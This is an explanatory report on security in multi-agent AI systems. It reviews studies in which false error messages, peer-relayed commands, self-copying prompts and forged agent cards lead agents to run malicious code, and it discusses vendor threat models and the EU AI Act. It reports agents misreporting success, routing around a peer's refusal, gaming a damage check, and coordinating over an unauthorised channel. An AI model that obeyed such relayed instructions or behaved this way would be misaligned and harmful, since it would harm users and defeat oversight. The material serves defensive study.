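When several AI agents share a task, an attacker who cannot reach the most powerful agent directly may reach it through a weaker one. Such a cross-agent attack is hard to stop with a defence that protects only one agent, because the harmful request can come from another agent whose requests are normally genuine.

### The refund agent split in two

Suppose the shop replaces the refund agent with two agents. An intake agent reads the customers' messages and the help pages but cannot pay anyone. A payments agent can use the refund tool but reads only the intake agent's requests. Each agent has its own filter, and the action gate still checks every payment. The split is sensible because strangers can no longer write directly to the agent that issues refunds.

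An attacker has a real order for a 90-euro lamp, which arrived in perfect condition. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes that the lamp arrived broken, and that a member of staff looked at the photographs yesterday and approved a refund. The intake agent's filter finds a polite complaint and lets it through.
2. The intake agent summarises the case for the payments agent: staff have confirmed the damage, please refund 90 euros.
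3. The payments agent's filter checks the summary, which is short, businesslike and from the right sender.
4. The payments agent calls the refund tool. The order passes all the gate's checks, and the shop pays.

The mistake happens in step 2, where the intake agent presents a customer's claim as a colleague's finding. The payments agent's filter never receives the customer's message, so it cannot detect the change. The intake agent's filter receives the message but not the staff records, which would show that nobody looked at any photographs, so it cannot detect the attack either.

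A single agent might have made the same mistake, but it would at least have had the customer's own words when it decided. Splitting the agent made it harder for a stranger to give orders to the refund tool, but it also made it more likely that a stranger's claim would reach the tool without a record of where it came from.

### Kinds of cross-agent attack

Companies often have separate products or teams for hostile input, logins and permissions, and server security. Cross-agent attacks do not fit neatly into these categories.

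| Kind | Example at the shop | Closest category | Why it falls between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed injection | The intake agent passes on an instruction from a customer. A self-spreading prompt also makes each agent copy it into new messages | Input attack | The text arrives from a genuine colleague, so a filter for strangers' text may not check it |
| Misuse of a peer's authority | The intake agent cannot pay refunds, but it gets the payments agent to pay one that the customer is not owed | Identity failure | Both agents are who they claim to be, but nothing shows on whose behalf they are acting |
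| Forged identity | Another program sends requests in the intake agent's name | Identity failure | If the name is only a line of text, a customer can forge it by typing it |
| Message altered in transit | An intruder changes a 19-euro refund to 90 euros between the two agents | Infrastructure failure | The altered amount reaches the payments agent as ordinary input |
| Poisoned shared memory | A store that both agents read contains a false note about the returns policy | Input attack if a customer got an agent to write the note, infrastructure failure if an intruder edited the store | The agents read the same note either way |
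| Harm assembled from harmless parts | The payments agent refunds a lamp, and a deliveries agent sends a replacement for the same lamp | None of the three | There may be no hostile text, false identity or compromised machine |

The lamp attack combines a relayed claim with misuse of the payments agent's authority. It requires only an ordinary lie, with no instruction to an AI system.

Harm is hardest to attribute to anyone when it comes from a combination of harmless actions. Chu counts such harm among the ways agents differ from plain language models, because it results from combining actions that each agent was authorised to take. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a case that would worry the shop. One agent causes a payment to fail halfway, and another retries it repeatedly before the system has determined whether the first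 attempt went through. The system pays more than once but logs only one successful payment.

### A false error message

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested what happens when an attacker controls only a web page or file that a group of agents reads. They used three open-source systems, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. Most set-ups had an orchestrator, an agent that reads the other agents' reports and decides which of them acts next.

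In the basic attack, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file. The file-reading agent opens it and finds what looks like a security error, with a notice that the file can be viewed only by running it as a program. The agent reports this to the orchestrator, which treats it as an obstacle to the user's task and tells a third agent to run the file. Running it gives the attacker remote control of the computer. The web version begins with a page that directs the agents to download such a file.

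Triedman and colleagues ran every combination of system, model, user request and error message ten times. The web attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on the orchestrator. (A simple average of the rates they list for each model gives 49% to 77%, so the 45% to 64% range may be slightly low.) Three older prompt-injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user directly asked it to, but it ran the code in 58% to 90% of web attack runs.

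Triedman and colleagues present this as a different attack from prompt injection because it targets the reports that agents use to coordinate. But a false error message that an agent obeys is also untrusted text acting as an instruction. The older injection templates in their comparison were not adapted to these systems, and Nasr and colleagues showed how much adaptation can help an attacker. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that coordination gives attackers new wording to exploit than it is evidence that these systems resist ordinary injection.

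A model's refusal protects the system only if the other agents treat it as a reason to stop. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment that it should not be executed, and the agent that runs code executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

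These tests used models from 2024, so the success rates are little evidence of how current models would do. Newer models don't remove the weakness in the design, because an orchestrator still has to act on reports from agents that read strangers' text.

### A command from a peer

*The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that refuses a malicious command will obey it when another agent passes it on. The command installed software that gave the attacker remote access. It reached the model in a direct message, in white text hidden in a document the agent retrieved, or in a request from a peer agent that had read such a document. The agents had instructions to work securely.

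The paper exists in two versions with very different results.

| Route of the command | Earlier version, 17 models | Later version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | 7 obeyed (41.2%) | 17 obeyed (94.4%) |
| Hidden in a retrieved document | 9 obeyed (52.9%) | 15 obeyed (83.3%) |
| Request from a peer agent | 14 obeyed (82.4%) | 18 obeyed (100%) |

The difference arose mainly because the later version gave each model more chances to fail. The earlier version tested one form of the malicious command. The later one combined two covering messages with three forms of the command, ran each of the six combinations up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded.

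The later version also changed the list of models, dropping a small Llama model and adding GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This cannot explain the rise to 100%, because the three models that had resisted a peer in the earlier version (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B) were all tested again and all failed. The figures therefore give the share of models that obeyed one particular attack (82.4%) and the share that obeyed at least one of several (100%), not the chance that a single attempt will work.

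In both versions, models obey peers most readily, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the earlier version, eight of the ten models that refused the direct command obeyed it when it came from a peer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed the direct command but refused it from a peer. In the later version, the two routes differ by only one model, partly because the large number of attempts pushes every figure towards 100%. One of the six combinations allows a fairer comparison. It worked on all 18 models through a peer and on an average of about 78% through the other two routes, a figure calculated from the overall rate of 85.2%.

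Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as trustworthy. Another possible explanation is that the first agent may have left out the hidden message's odd spelling and urgent demands when it wrote its request, which would have given the second agent less evidence of an attack. If excessive trust is the problem, the shop could instruct the payments agent to be suspicious of the other agent. If the first agent leaves out the evidence, that instruction would do little good, and the payments agent would need the original message.

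In a further test with three models, the success of the attack through a peer depended on the second agent's tool. The researchers first replaced that agent's unrestricted command line with a tool that could only check whether a computer answers on a network. The attack failed because the second agent picked out the computer's address and dropped the malicious command attached to it. When the tool was instead a file-search program with an option to run other commands, the attack succeeded with all three models. An action gate would therefore have to check the tool's options as well as its name.

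### Prompts that copy themselves

A relayed instruction can spread further if it includes a command for each agent to repeat it. Triedman and colleagues summarise two studies of such prompts. In 2024, Lee and Tiwari found that self-copying prompts led groups of agents running GPT-4o to take harmful actions, such as leaking data, more than 80% of the time. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues spread a prompt through a simulated company's email system, where each employee's assistant retrieved old emails to help write new ones. How far the prompt spread depended on the model and the retrieval settings.

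A filter can contain an outbreak of this kind without catching every copy. Suppose each affected agent writes to four colleagues, and half of them copy the prompt. Each affected agent then affects two more on average, and the prompt spreads. If a filter blocks 95% of the copies, the average becomes

4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.1,

and the outbreak soon dies out. In general, the prompt stops spreading when each affected agent affects fewer than one other on average.

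This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent. If every agent uses an identical copy of the filter, a prompt that gets past one copy will get past all of them, and the average stays at two. Cohen and colleagues tried a filter that compares each new email with the earlier emails in the chain and looks for copied text. It does not need to recognise hostile wording, but it could also flag legitimate emails, because people often quote one another.

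Injected prompts do not always spread from one agent to another. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a group chat a secret and tried to extract it with prompt injection. The agent revealed the secret in one case, but the other two agents did not repeat it. This is weak evidence against self-spreading prompts, because the researchers ran each test only three to five times with a small, older model, and the injected prompt was not designed to copy itself.

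### Agents that misrepresent themselves

In the A2A protocol, a standard for communication between agents, each agent publishes a card with its name, abilities and address. An orchestrator can have a language model read the cards and choose which agent to send a task to.

Qiao and colleagues used 106 requests to book plane tickets to test whether an attacker could influence this choice. They copied the ticketing agent's card, replaced the address with one representing a malicious agent, and altered the wording. When they repeated the description three times, the models chose the longer card about 90% of the time. A card with a positive description beat one with a negative description about 98% of the time. Even when two descriptions were similar in tone, the models chose the more positive one 84% of the time.

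The attacker in this test does not break any login or steal any key. A digital signature on the card would show who published it, but not whether the description is true. The shop can avoid the problem by giving the intake agent a fixed address for the payments agent. A fixed address would not suit a travel assistant that has to find new agents as it works. Somebody would need to approve agents before that assistant could choose them.

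A name inside a message does not prove who sent it. Nguyen and colleagues describe dashboards that take an agent's name from text the agent supplies. A compromised agent could label its output as the security auditor's, and the dashboard would show it to staff under that name.

### Shared memory

The effect of a false note in memory depends on who reads it. Keeping separate notes for each customer would confine a false rule, such as "gold members need no proof of purchase", to the customer who planted it. If both agents instead share one memory for all customers, the payments agent could read the rule the next day while handling another customer's refund. It has never exchanged a message with the person who planted the note, so a check on messages between the agents would find nothing.

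Deleting the note may not remove the false rule. Some systems regularly condense old notes into summaries to save space, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that a summary can lose the record of its sources. If a summary of the shop's refund practice already includes the false rule, the rule stays there after the note is deleted, and nobody can tell which other summaries it reached.

The shop can reduce this risk by keeping rules and observations apart. Agents may write observations about a customer, such as a preference for email, but only staff may write rules that apply to everyone. Each summary should also list the notes it was based on, so that staff can find and rebuild any summary that used a false note. These measures limit the damage from a false note, but do not prevent a customer from planting one.

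### How the frameworks place these attacks

OWASP has a separate top ten for AI agents, with codes that start with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative. Three entries are especially relevant here. ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication, concerns the channel between agents. ASI08, cascading failures, concerns faults that spread from one agent to others. ASI10, rogue agents, concerns agents that depart from their intended purpose.

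The lamp attack fits none of them well. The message between the agents is genuine, only one refund goes wrong, and the intake agent is misled but not rogue. The closest entry is probably ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, because the attacker benefits from the payments agent's authority. A vendor that claims to cover ASI07 because it encrypts messages between agents has therefore not addressed this attack.

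ATLAS has a technique for prompts that copy themselves. But it sorts attacks by the attacker's steps, so an attack that passes through several agents would appear in several places, and a buyer could not easily use ATLAS to check whether a product covers the whole attack.

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies threats that an earlier OWASP guide left out. One is harm that arises only when individually safe agents act together. Another is an agent that sways others through its tone or apparent confidence. A third is that an agent reading messages from several others with different roles may mix up their contexts, as when a checking agent reads a shared message board.

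Nguyen and colleagues made the broadest comparison, scoring 16 frameworks from 1 to 3 on each of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. They then used a generative AI model to find threats in each part and explain how each one differed from known threats to single agents, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI carried out the first review. The researchers arranged the threats into 193 main items in nine categories.

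The team used an AI model to help cover many components, but this affects what the scores mean. The model had to say why each threat was special to multi-agent systems, which could have led it to overstate small differences. For example, one item, tricking people into approving an action with a keyboard shortcut, is an old problem with web pages. Three others describe self-copying prompts in shared conversation history, in saved memory and in AutoGen's group chat, so how well a framework handles such prompts in general could affect its score on all three. Each item also counts equally, whether attackers have used it or the model only reasoned that they might. The team was still searching the literature for evidence on each threat when it published.

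OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, and ATLAS had 52.8%. According to the paper, however, no framework covers a majority of any category. These two claims cannot be based on the same measure, because a framework that covered at most half of every category would cover at most 96 of the 193 items, and 65.3% is 126 items.

The two statements probably use different thresholds. The 65.3% counts items on which OWASP's framework scored at least 2. The framework received the top score of 3 on only 14.5% of items (28), which would be consistent with a lack of majority coverage if "coverage" there means a 3. This is an inference, because the abstract does not define the term. Either way, the 65.3% measures how much material the framework contains on a list of threats, not the share of attacks a company would stop by following OWASP's advice.

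Research on these threats is also uneven. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by how slowly the attack works. Some papers counted more than once, giving 144 placements. Only nine of these placements were for slow attacks on coordination between agents, on the wider supply of agents and tools, or on their governance. One person did all the sorting, so the exact number could change, but a vendor will find few published tests to support a claim to cover these attacks.

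### Coordination without an attacker

Agents can also cause harm together when no outsider has instructed them to. According to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, hundreds of OpenAI's agents in a security evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR reported that the agents had first exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised.

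Coordination can also go wrong in less dramatic ways. Suppose the shop's agents share notes on how to close cases quickly. The intake agent records that the payments agent asks fewer questions when a request contains the phrase "damage verified". It starts using the phrase in every request, and refunds go out faster. The shop has lost its check on damage claims, even though no customer has lied and each agent is following its notes.

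When harmful behaviour begins with the agents, a filter that looks for hostile text from outside has nothing to find, and a threat model that lists only customers, criminals and dishonest suppliers doesn't cover the case. The action gate still helps, because its limits apply whatever led the agents to make a request.

Agents are harder to stop from coordinating when they have to communicate to do their jobs. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* raises the possibility that agents develop codes that get past safety checks. Paraphrasing every message between agents would destroy a code that depends on exact wording, but the paper also warns that a changed message may lose context that the next agent needs. In the shop, a paraphrase that dropped "not" from "not yet refunded" could cost money.

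If agents do not need to communicate, the stronger measure is to remove their means of doing so. Separate machines, separate storage and network rules can enforce this without interpreting any messages. The claim that the agents are isolated then depends on finding every shared resource, including any folder or website that two agents can both write to.

### Remedies

*Authenticated messages* carry a code that lets the recipient detect a forged sender or a change made in transit. Software outside the language model should generate the code, because a model that holds the secret key might reveal it or sign whatever an attacker asks it to. Each message also needs a unique number, so that an intruder cannot record a genuine refund request and send it again.

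Authentication does not stop the lamp attack, because a signature proves where a message came from but not whether its contents are true. The real intake agent wrote the summary, so its signature is valid.

Giving each agent its own credentials also helps. Nguyen and colleagues describe 20 agents that share a database password. If one of them looks up every employee's salary, the log shows which password was used but not which agent used it.

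*Authority that shrinks when delegated* limits what one agent can get another to do. When a customer logs in, software outside the models issues a permission, such as "refund this order once, up to 90 euros, within the next hour". The intake agent can pass on this permission or a narrower one, but cannot widen it. If P₀ is the set of actions allowed at the start and P₁, P₂ and so on are the permissions after each handover, the rule is

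P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

No agent in the chain can then use the permission for an action outside P₀. The payments agent may be able to refund any order in the shop, but when acting for this customer it can refund only this order. If a supervising agent instead hands its own passwords to the agents below it, authority can accumulate along the chain.

This remedy would have stopped the attack by Triedman and colleagues if the user's request had carried permission to read files but not to run them. But strict permissions may also block legitimate changes of plan, and groups of agents are useful partly because they try another approach when the first one fails. The system can ask the user for more permission, but people tire of such requests. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a task passing through five agents may produce five approval requests, which users then accept without reading.

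The lamp attack gets past this remedy too, because the false refund is for the attacker's own order and the permission allows it. To stop the attack, the shop needs to know where the claim of damage came from.

*Tracking where data came from* means attaching a label to each piece of information and keeping it through every handover. Anything an agent writes after reading a customer's message would carry the label "customer". The gate could then refuse to treat "staff have confirmed the damage" as confirmation, because the sentence would be labelled "customer".

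However, the customer label would spread to every refund request, because everything the intake agent writes is based partly on a customer's message. A rule that sent all of these requests to staff would make the payments agent pointless. Software cannot reliably tell which words of a summary came from which source, because the language model mixes them. The shop can avoid this problem by using the summary only to explain the case and getting the facts that matter elsewhere. The gate would take the order number from the customer's login and look up the damage check in the staff records, which the intake agent cannot write to.

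This stops the lamp attack, as long as the staff records are accurate and the attacker has no access to them. It works because the shop has an independent record of damage, but many decisions have no such record. For example, if the shop refunds customers who say a lamp is uglier than its picture, no database can confirm the claim.

*System-wide monitoring* collects the agents' messages and actions in one place. It is the only one of these remedies that can detect a refund and a replacement for the same lamp when each agent has acted within its permission. To do this, the monitor needs a case number that stays the same across all the agents. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a loan decision made by four agents that keep separate logs. Using illustrative figures rather than measurements, they say an investigator would need four and a half hours to reconstruct the decision from those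 logs, compared with half an hour from a single record.

A monitor should look at the whole case instead of adding up the alarms from each agent. If a request passes through five agents whose filters each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary messages, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

A shop with 10,000 requests a day would have about 490 false alarms instead of 100. All five filters could still miss the lamp attack, because none of them compares the customer's message with the staff records.

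Adding an agent to check the others has a similar weakness. If the checking agent receives only the intake agent's summary, it will approve the false claim for the same reason the payments agent did. It needs its own access to the original message and the records. A monitor that uses a language model also reads text from attackers, so an attacker can try to mislead it along with the agents it checks.

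### What each defence may claim

A defence on the payments agent can support firm claims about that agent's actions, but not about whether the requests the agent receives are deceptive. The table assumes that the system-wide defence covers every agent involved and is not controlled by an attacker.

| Kind of attack | Defence on one agent | System-wide defence |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed injection and self-spreading prompts | May claim to block a measured share, if it checks messages from other agents as well as strangers | May also claim to contain the spread, if tested with prompts that get past its filters |
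| Misuse of a peer's authority | May claim to prevent actions that its gate forbids, whoever requests them | May claim to prevent actions outside the permission that the user's request carried |
| Forged identity | May claim to reject messages without a valid signature, but not to detect a stolen key | May claim to detect some stolen keys from unusual behaviour |
| Message altered in transit | May claim to reject altered messages only if the sender signs them | May claim to prevent undetected changes between the agents it covers |
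| Poisoned shared memory | Exclude notes by other agents, unless it checks each note when its own agent reads it | May claim containment, if it limits who can write rules and can trace notes into summaries |
| Harm assembled from harmless parts | Exclude | May claim to detect combinations for which somebody has written a rule |

A system-wide defence is also limited to the parts of the system its operator controls. If the shop's deliveries agent sends requests to a courier company's agent, the shop can sign its own messages and limit the permission it passes on, but it cannot inspect the courier agent's memory or monitor the courier's other customers. The shop should claim coverage only up to the point where the request leaves its control, and it should treat the courier's replies as untrusted input even when their signatures are valid.

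## How to state the scope of a defence, and when an exclusion is fair

In February 2026, the security company LayerX reported that one calendar entry could make Anthropic's assistant, Claude, run a stranger's code on a user's computer. Anthropic declined to fix the flaw because it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The two companies agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether Anthropic may exclude the attack from its threat model.

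### A calendar entry that runs code

Claude Desktop Extensions connect Claude to other services and to programs on the user's computer through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to tools. They install with one click, like browser add-ons, but they run without a sandbox and with the user's own permissions.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack made through a calendar event. The attacker names the event "Task Management" and writes instructions in it to download and run some code, with no hidden text or clever wording. The user then asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude reads the event and passes the instructions to another extension, Desktop Commander, which can run commands.

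Neither Anthropic nor the outside experts interviewed for CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) disputed that this works, but it does not work on every installation. Geordie AI, another security company, points out that Claude Desktop cannot run code by default, so the user must have enabled both the calendar and a tool that executes commands. Anthropic adds that the user must also have allowed the tools to run without prompts, which would explain why LayerX saw no request for confirmation.

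LayerX researcher Roy Paz scored the flaw himself, giving it the maximum severity of 10 on a public scoring system called CVSS. A 10 implies that the victim does nothing, but here the victim has to ask Claude about the calendar. Under CVSS version 3, counting that request as user interaction and leaving everything else at its worst value would give 9.6, which is still critical.

Anthropic mainly argues that users choose which extensions to install and what those extensions may do, so the security boundary depends on their choices and on the computer's existing controls. It recommends the same caution with extensions as with any third-party software. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reports that, according to LayerX, Anthropic also reasoned that a fix would limit Claude's ability to combine tools. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, defended Anthropic's position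 to CSO Online, saying that chaining actions is the purpose of an agent and that companies should control which extensions their staff install.

LayerX objects that Claude passes data from a low-risk source to a high-risk tool without asking the user. Paz told CSO Online that when he tested rival assistants from Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft, they asked for permission before going beyond the user's instruction. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, added that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for its programming tool, Claude Code, so unsafe chaining was not inherent to agents.

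LayerX has the better argument about the calendar. Anthropic's advice would protect a user from a malicious extension, but both extensions in this attack do what they advertise, so a user who inspected them carefully would find nothing wrong. The malicious part arrives later, in an invitation from a stranger. Anthropic has a stronger case on the confirmation prompts, because a user who turns them off for a tool that can run any command has accepted a lot of risk.

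No fix appears to have been publicly announced. Akamai has since bought LayerX and republished the report with its original wording, so the report's statement that the flaw remains open describes the situation in February. Anthropic has given similar answers to other researchers. VentureBeat lists one report that Anthropic classified as out of scope in April, another that it called "expected", and a third that it declined as outside its threat model. But Anthropic does not reject every such report. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes a different route to running code through Claude Desktop. Anthropic acknowledged it as valid and planned to close it by retiring the feature.

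### Refusals and bounty rules elsewhere

Google refused to fix a comparable flaw in its Gemini assistant in 2025. The attack, called ASCII smuggling, hides instructions in characters that a model reads but a person does not see. An attacker can put them in an email or calendar invitation and wait for the user to request a summary. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Google said the attack "can only result in social engineering", which means tricking a person. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) notes that this makes the user responsible. But users cannot be suspicious of text they cannot see. BGR also reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, so a defence was evidently feasible.

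GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, had a flaw that let an attacker inject a prompt through a file name. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor did not consider this a security issue because a feature called Workspace Trust should mitigate it. Workspace Trust asks programmers whether they trust whoever wrote the files in a folder before the editor runs code from it. This is a better answer than Google's because it names another defence, which researchers can test. That defence still relies on programmers understanding that a file name can carry instructions.

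Companies also exclude attacks from their bug bounties, the programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Such an exclusion doesn't necessarily mean that the company's defences don't cover the attack. The bounty policy that Anthropic published in May 2026 excludes compromises involving insiders, for example, although the company's 2025 security standard was meant to stop most insiders. Few companies want to pay outsiders to recruit their staff. Anthropic's policy also excludes jailbreaks but gives a separate address for reporting them. Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, its programming tool, and gave no reward for reporting them because it was already working on them (Willison, 2025). Google at least accepted that it was responsible for fixing these flaws.

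OpenAI accepts reports of third-party prompt injection against its agents, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. A threshold like this keeps out reports that staff cannot reproduce, but an attack that falls below it can still be dangerous, because an attacker can repeat it until it works.

### Four tests of a fair exclusion

An exclusion is fair if it passes four tests:

1. The defender has stated the assumption behind it.
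2. Somebody else can cover the excluded attack, and does.
3. The people who rely on the defence can find this out before they are harmed.
4. The excluded attack is not the easiest way to cause the harm that the defence claims to stop.

One exclusion in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* does well on the first three. It applies to an MCP server that the client program starts on the same computer. The MCP project's software does not protect either program from the other, because a malicious server is already running code on the machine and the client already controls the server it started. The policy says that the connection "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs the server with reduced permissions must enforce that separation themselves. A developer who reads this knows the assumption, the reason for it and what is left to do.

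*A stated assumption* is the easiest test to pass, but the assumption must be stated before the dispute. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code makes users responsible for reviewing commands before they approve them. Its May bounty policy also makes users responsible for a mode that accepts file edits automatically. That policy does not mention MCP servers, so a researcher could not have used it to predict Anthropic's answer about the calendar.

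For *cover by somebody else*, it matters how many people would have to act. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* describes another flaw that Anthropic called expected behaviour, which affects up to 200,000 servers. Each operator could in theory add protection, but OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that developers who build on the protocol inherit the risk without knowing it. A fix by the supplier would be more reliable than depending on every operator to act, because some may never hear of the problem.

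The test of *what users can know* is hard to pass when permissions combine. A user may know that one extension reads the calendar and another runs commands, but not realise that together they let a stranger run commands. Consent justifies an exclusion even less when nobody is present to give it. Adversa AI reported an attack on Claude Code that needs one click on a programmer's machine but none on an automated build server. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model.

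Vendors are most likely to overlook the test of *the easiest way to the same harm*. Users lose little when a defence excludes an intruder who already controls the operating system, because that intruder can already run code without Claude. A calendar invitation is easy to send, and the attacker needs no access to the computer. A product that withstands difficult attacks on the user's machine but excludes attacks through calendar invitations protects users much less than it seems to.

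A defender can sometimes respond to a failed test without stopping the attack. If the assumption is hidden, the defender can publish it. If nobody can cover the attack, the defender can describe it as an accepted risk, as the shop might with customers who learn its voucher rule. But if the excluded attack is the easiest route to the harm, documenting the exclusion is not enough, and the defender has to weaken the main claim or strengthen the defence.

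By these tests, Anthropic could fairly exclude malicious extensions and the damage a command tool does at its user's request. Excluding instructions from calendar invitations is unfair to ordinary users, because it fails the last two tests and only some users have an IT department to protect them. A fairer statement would be: "Claude may act on instructions in calendar entries that strangers write. If you let a command tool run without approval prompts, an attacker can use such an entry to take over your computer." Many users would probably turn the prompts back on after reading that.

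### Narrow claims and broad claims

One objection to narrow scopes is that they leave some risks uncovered. The shop's filter vendor may exclude the server, the cloud company may exclude the software on it, and the model provider may exclude the shop's tools. Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they may leave nobody responsible for a password stored in the gateway. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, for instance, excludes the underlying AI model and its training data. That is sensible for a company that supplies a connector, but its customers still need somebody to check the model.

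Broader claims would not close these gaps, because a filter vendor cannot protect the cloud company's servers even if it promises to. Only the shop has contracts with all the other parties, so it has to compare their exclusions. It can do this only if each supplier has written its exclusions down, which is a reason for narrow and explicit scopes.

False reassurance is a more serious problem. A buyer remembers "blocks prompt injection" and forgets the exceptions listed on page 40. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that security researcher Johann Rehberger got past the safeguards of Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature. By his paraphrase, Anthropic replied that the feature has a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". That describes a classifier accurately, but it helps users only if they read it before they switch the feature on. The remedy is to put the exclusion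 beside the claim, in the same size type, and to name the harm that can still happen.

No test could confirm a claim such as "complete protection for AI agents", because there is no complete list of attacks to try. After a break-in, the vendor can also say that the attack was really a configuration error. These problems remain even if, as people who favour broad claims can argue, customers care about outcomes. The shop wants to stop losing money to fraud, and it cares little whether a thief used a planted comment or a stolen password.

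A vendor could make a broad promise meaningful by backing it with money, for example by repaying the shop up to 50,000 euros a year for false refunds. The shop would have some protection even against attacks that nobody had listed. However, the vendor would still have to define a false refund in the contract and specify whether fraud by the shop's own staff counts, which amounts to writing a scope statement.

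### Threats, assumptions, objectives and rationale

Security engineers already have a form for such statements. The Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408), set out how independent laboratories evaluate security products. The vendor writes a security target, a document that begins with the threats, the organisation's security rules, and the assumptions about where customers will use the product. The vendor then lists security objectives, some for the product and some for its surroundings, and explains in a rationale how they deal with every threat, rule and assumption. More detailed requirements follow, and the laboratory checks the product against them.

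For the refund agent's action gate, a small part of the document might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Threat 1 | Somebody whose text the model reads gets the shop to pay a refund of more than 100 euros |
| Threat 2 | An intruder in the gateway pays a refund directly through the payment company |
| Assumption | Staff who can change the refund limit do not abuse that power |
| Objective for the gate | Refuse every request above the limit |
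| Objectives for the surroundings | Keep the payment password only on the gate's server; require two people to change the limit |
| Rationale | The gate's refusal counters Threat 1. The location of the password counters Threat 2. The rule about two people supports the assumption |

The links in the rationale show omissions. If the shop deletes the objective about the password, nothing counters Threat 2. If it buys a filter that corresponds to no threat, rule or assumption, the filter has no place in the document, and the shop can question the expense.

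The standard also requires every assumption to be supported by objectives for the product's surroundings, not by the product's own objectives. If the vendor of the gate assumes that staff are honest, it therefore has to tell the shop what to do to make that assumption reasonable. This requirement is close to the test of whether somebody else covers the excluded attack.

A vendor can follow this form and still choose convenient assumptions. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002 at the fourth of seven assurance levels. The evaluation used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, a standard set of requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but it gave little assurance to a company with a Windows server on the public internet, and a buyer who knew only the level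 could easily have missed that.

### What European law requires

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. High-risk systems include many that rank job applicants or decide who gets credit. Where appropriate, their security measures must address the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes (evasion), attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The measures should prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

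The duty applies to the whole system. A company that sells only a filter may exclude training poisoning, but the provider of a recruitment system that uses the filter cannot rely on that exclusion. Article 25 requires the provider to agree in writing with most of its suppliers on the information and technical help it needs. Article 13 also requires it to tell its customers what level of cybersecurity it has tested and what circumstances could reduce that level, so in practice it must publish part of a scope statement.

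The words "where appropriate" leave it unclear how much protection is enough. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" does not obviously cover agents that cause harm together without an attacker, although other duties in the Act, such as risk management, may apply to them.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The refund agent probably falls into neither high-risk category.

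The shop's model provider may have a separate duty. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should set a security goal that specifies which threat actors they intend to defend against, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers they expect. They must also take account of the models' current and expected capabilities when setting the goal.

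Naming the attackers makes the claim easier to question, as RAND's five levels do for claims about the theft of model weights. However, the security goal concerns theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, so a provider could meet it while its model still followed instructions in planted comments. Customers may not be able to read the full goal, because the code calls for public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The shop can still ask its provider whether it has signed the code and which attackers its security goal covers.

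### A scope statement for the refund agent

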